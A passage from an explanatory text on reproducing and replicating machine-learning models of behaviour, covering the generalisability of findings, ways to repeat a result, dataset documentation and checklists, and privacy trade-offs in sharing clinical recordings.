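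When Recht's group rebuilt the ImageNet benchmark with new pictures, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done better on the old pictures generally did better on the new ones too. A similar result for depression models would reassure someone choosing between two of them, but not a clinic that needs to know how many patients its model will miss.

### Claims that outrun the sample of situations

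Even an honest analysis of a large sample can support a much narrower claim than the one in the abstract. In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni argues that researchers use statistics to generalise from their participants to other people, but don't account for how results might vary with other stimuli, tasks and research sites, even though their conclusions cover those too. In one of his examples, dozens of laboratories tried to replicate the finding that describing a robber's face makes people worse at recognising it later. They all showed the same video, so they got a precise result for that video, which might differ for videos of other robbers.

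Earlier psychologists had raised similar worries. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein, who doubted that even replicable results would hold under "minor variations in stimulus conditions".

Yarkoni's point is easy to put into numbers for a model. Let $n$ people each answer one of $k$ sets of questions, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance between people and let $\tau^2$ be the variance in the model's accuracy between sets of questions. The standard error of the overall accuracy, as an estimate for *other* people answering *other* questions, is roughly

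$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{k}}$$

Ana's team tested 200 people on one set of questions. At 85% accuracy, sampling people contributes about 2.5 percentage points of standard error. If accuracy typically varies by 5 points from one set of questions to another, the full standard error is 5.6 points. Recording 2,000 people with the same questions would lower it only to about 5.1. Splitting 200 people across ten sets of questions, with 20 people per set, would lower it to about 3.0.

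The main evidence that settings might matter less than this comes from *Many Labs 2* (2018), in which Klein and colleagues retested 28 psychology findings with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28, or 54%, replicated. Results differed very little between laboratory and online sessions, and little between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures. The size of an effect depended more on which finding was tested than on where or with whom.

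This is good evidence against excusing a failed replication by saying that the new participants were different, but weaker evidence against Yarkoni's argument. The sites followed common protocols, so comparing them couldn't show whether other stimuli would change the results. Nearly half of the effects also failed to replicate, and effects that don't exist can't vary much between countries.

The results are also little help in predicting whether a trained model will transfer. Psychologists usually compare two conditions, while a model often depends on absolute levels. If lack of sleep lengthened pauses by 0.1 seconds in every country, but rested people paused for 0.5 seconds on average in one country and 0.8 in another, a psychologist would find the same effect in both. But a model that learned in the first country to label anyone with pauses above 0.55 seconds as tired would label almost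 everyone in the second as tired. This could partly explain why mood models trained on phone data did so badly on new people, even though many psychological effects vary little between samples.

### Four ways to repeat a result from a trained model

For a trained model, "we repeated the study" can mean at least four things, and each can expose a different fault.

| What the second team does | Fault it can reveal | Fault it would miss |
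|---|---|---|
| Runs the same code and model on the same recordings | Missing files, coding mistakes, a wrongly reported score | A lucky training run, or leakage that the code repeats |
| Trains the model again on the same recordings | A score that depended on one run or one split of the data | Bad labels, or traces of the recording procedure |
| Labels the same recordings again | Labels that reflect the habits of a few annotators | Unusual participants, or a telltale room |
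| Records new people under the same protocol | A result peculiar to the original people, room or staff | Faults in the protocol itself |

Rerunning the code takes little effort, so a second team should do it first. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* notes that a successful rerun confirms only that the original team reported its analysis precisely. It is not evidence, for example, that a questionnaire meant to measure depression does so.

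Training involves chance, because a network usually starts from random values and is trained on the data in random order. Suppose five training runs give accuracies of 85%, 79%, 81%, 76% and 79%. The average is 80%, but a team that reported only its best run would publish 85%. The second team could also vary the first team's choices, such as clip length. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) recommends reporting results for all reasonable settings, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. If the model works with ten-second clips but fails with eight-second ones, the published result probably depended partly on a lucky choice of clip length.

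Bell and Kampman also distinguish verifying a result, with methods as close to the original as possible, from verifying a conclusion by independent means. They suggest rebuilding models from the paper without using its code. This is harder and can fail because the paper's description is vague, but the second team won't inherit mistakes from the first team's code.

Relabelling works best when the labels come from observers. Suppose a model matches 85% of the original annotators' labels for perceived sadness, but only 70% of the labels from new annotators who were given the same instructions and agree with each other as often as the first group did. The model has probably learned some of the first group's habits. Ana's label is harder to check this way, because her questionnaire asked about two weeks that are long past. A clinician could watch her interview and give an opinion, but that would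 be a label from another source.

Recording new people, the only true replication of the four, needs a large sample as well as a faithful copy of the protocol. Say the second team records 200 new people and gets 79%. The difference from 85% is six percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

$$0.06\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{200}+\frac{0.79\times0.21}{200}}\approx0.06\pm0.075$$

The model's score might have dropped by 13 points or not at all. The two teams should therefore agree, before recording anyone, on what would count as failure. For a screening tool, a minimum hit rate makes more sense as the criterion than a match with the first study, because patients need the tool to detect their condition whether or not the two studies agree.

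Tyner and colleagues warn that a replication may share a confound or a faulty measure with the original study, and so produce the same misleading result. A second team that copied Ellie's follow-up questions about therapy from the DAIC-WOZ interviews would copy the shortcut too. To catch this kind of fault, researchers have to change the protocol deliberately, for example by asking everyone the same questions.

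### Critiques of how researchers collect and reuse datasets

Many of these checks depend on information that nobody recorded. In *Data and its (dis)contents* (2021), a review of critiques of dataset practice, Amandalynne Paullada and colleagues describe a culture that rewards new models more than careful data work. They report that researchers gather whatever is easy to get, often from the web, and pay too little attention to who is in the data, whether those people consented and how annotators made their decisions. Later users treat the labels as facts. With recordings of behaviour, a second team might not know whether a participant smiled at a joke or because someone told them to.

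When a dataset becomes popular, its faults affect all the research that uses it. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch and colleagues traced the use of datasets in machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2020. Within most research tasks, papers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, many of which had been created for other tasks. More than half of all uses were of datasets from twelve institutions. A few groups therefore decide, mostly unintentionally, which people and situations a whole field studies.

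Sharing a dataset also has advantages. Bell and Kampman credit common benchmarks with putting researchers on an equal footing, and sharing also helps expose faults. Outsiders found the problem with Ellie's questions in DAIC-WOZ because they could get the interviews. If every team had kept a private collection, each might have had a similar problem that outsiders couldn't find. But it is a mistake to treat good results on one shared dataset as replications, because fifty papers that test fifty models on the same 47 people add no new people to the evidence.

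### Datasheets and checklists

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Timnit Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposes supplying missing information in a datasheet, which answers standard questions about why a team made a dataset, what it contains, how the team collected and labelled it, what uses would be unsuitable and who will maintain it. Ana's team would have to report that it recruited in one hospital, excluded people who take sedatives and discarded recordings with poor light.

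*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for what researchers do with data, which a datasheet does not cover. Its 32 items, agreed on by 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, health and the social sciences, are grouped into eight sections. These cover study design, computational reproducibility, data quality, data preparation, modelling, leakage, measures and their uncertainty, and how far the results generalize. Researchers who use the checklist have to justify their answers. For example, they must argue that their study avoids the main sources of leakage, which is harder to do without thinking than ticking a box.

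Datasets are unevenly documented. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every section the site recommends, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. This may be because good documentation attracts users, or because the owners of popular datasets have more time to write it. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about unsuitable uses would go, accounted for only 2.1% of the text.

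It is harder to establish whether documentation prevents errors, and most of the evidence comes from psychology and related fields. Brodeur and colleagues found that 87.5% of articles with a clear README, the file that explains how to run the code, were fully reproducible from the final data. The figure was 48.3% for articles with an unclear README and 50% for those with none. But only 16 articles had a clear README, and teams that write clear instructions may be more careful in general.

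A randomised comparison avoids that problem. In *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce one study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams with the original code verified 95.7% of the results, compared with 89.3% for teams with only a description of the methods. Sharing code seems to help, though by less than the README figures might suggest, and a single study with survey data may be an easy case. A behavioural model with thousands of undocumented settings would be much harder to rebuild from a description.

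Incentives can increase data sharing. Bell and Kampman cite a journal that began awarding badges for open practices, after which the share of its papers with public data rose from 3% to 39%. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before a study, is less effective if nobody compares the plan with the finished paper. Of the 50 preregistered articles that Brodeur and colleagues' teams examined, 42 departed from the plan, and 17 of those disclosed none of the changes. Fewer than half of the plans explained how the researchers would clean their data. For a model trained on video, cleaning includes deciding which faces are too dark or too far from the camera to include.

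*REFORMS* bases its items on errors that reviewers have found in earlier papers, so it should help, but it doesn't measure whether papers that use it contain fewer errors. Its questions still seem worth an afternoon of a team's time. Answering them would have exposed several of the problems in lie detection, including tests on speakers who were also in the training data. Hullman and colleagues caution that openness cannot make a study reliable if its measurements are mostly noise, and this applies to all such remedies. For example, a datasheet for 20 badly labelled interviews usefully tells readers the sample size and how the labelling went wrong, but it does not add interviews or correct the labels.

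### Sharing recordings and protecting people

Sharing recordings of behaviour can harm the people in them, even though most advice on reproducibility is to share more. A spreadsheet of reaction times reveals little about anyone, but if a participant is filmed discussing her mood, an employer or former partner who gets a copy could recognise her by her face or voice. Blurring her face and altering her voice would protect her better, but would also remove much of what the model is supposed to learn from.

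Removing names isn't enough to make participants anonymous. As the GLOBEM data showed, phone and fitness-tracker records can often identify a participant. Transcripts can also contain identifying details such as a street, a rare illness or a child's school.

Statistics on data sharing can fail to distinguish researchers who withhold data out of caution from those who are careless. Miske and colleagues counted data as unavailable even when a paper explained that ethical or legal limits prevented sharing. Their sample contained only 11 such cases, all in economics, so this hardly affected their results. The effect could be large in a sample of papers on depression interviews, and a low rate of public data would then be a poor measure of the field's honesty.

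A team can choose between several levels of access, and each one limits which checks other people can make.

| What others receive | What they can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full recordings, under a signed agreement | Rerunning, retraining, relabelling, tests for shortcuts | The team cannot get copies back if someone breaks the agreement |
| Facial and vocal measurements only | Rerunning and retraining from that point on | No relabelling from the video, and few tests for background cues |
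| Access to recordings on the team's own server | The same as with full recordings | Somebody has to run the server and check what leaves it |
| The protocol, code and trained model | Replication with new people | No check on the original recordings or labels |

DAIC-WOZ is a mixture of the first two, since researchers can get the audio and transcripts but only measurements of the participants' faces, not the video. Nobody outside the original team can check those measurements against the video or hire new annotators to watch it.

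For most clinical recordings, a controlled server seems the best compromise. Outside researchers can send code to the server and get back scores, or visit to label the clips, but they can't take any video away. For instance, they could run the silence-only test on Ana's interview without hearing her answers. The team should still publish its code and each annotator's votes, after checking that no comment in the files identifies anyone.

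Permanent archives also conflict with participants' right to withdraw. Some teams working with Brodeur and colleagues found shared files that appeared to have changed after publication, so they recommend repositories that keep fixed versions. But Ana may withdraw her consent, and a fixed version would still contain her video. Suppose ten of the 200 participants withdraw. The original model was right about 170 people, or 85%, but its accuracy on the remaining 190 could be anywhere from 84.2% to 89.5%, depending on which ten left. A second team that got 88% might wrongly suspect an error. The original team can delete the withdrawn recordings and prevent this confusion by keeping a public record of how many people left each version and the recalculated score.

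These questions are easiest to settle before recording. The drivers' team could ask each driver for separate permission to use the data within the team, give outside researchers access on a server, and release transcripts. It could also make clear that the firm will never have access. Drivers who refuse outside access could still take part. If they differ from the others, perhaps because more of them are depressed, the shared data will not represent the full dataset, so the team should publish the model's results for both groups.

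A second team could replicate the results with new drivers at another delivery firm without seeing any of the original recordings, including Tomasz's video. They would use the same five questions and the same rules for recruiting and diagnosing drivers, and test the trained model on the new drivers. A trained model can sometimes reveal details of its training data, so the original team should either check for that before releasing the model, or keep it and run it on recordings that the second team sends.
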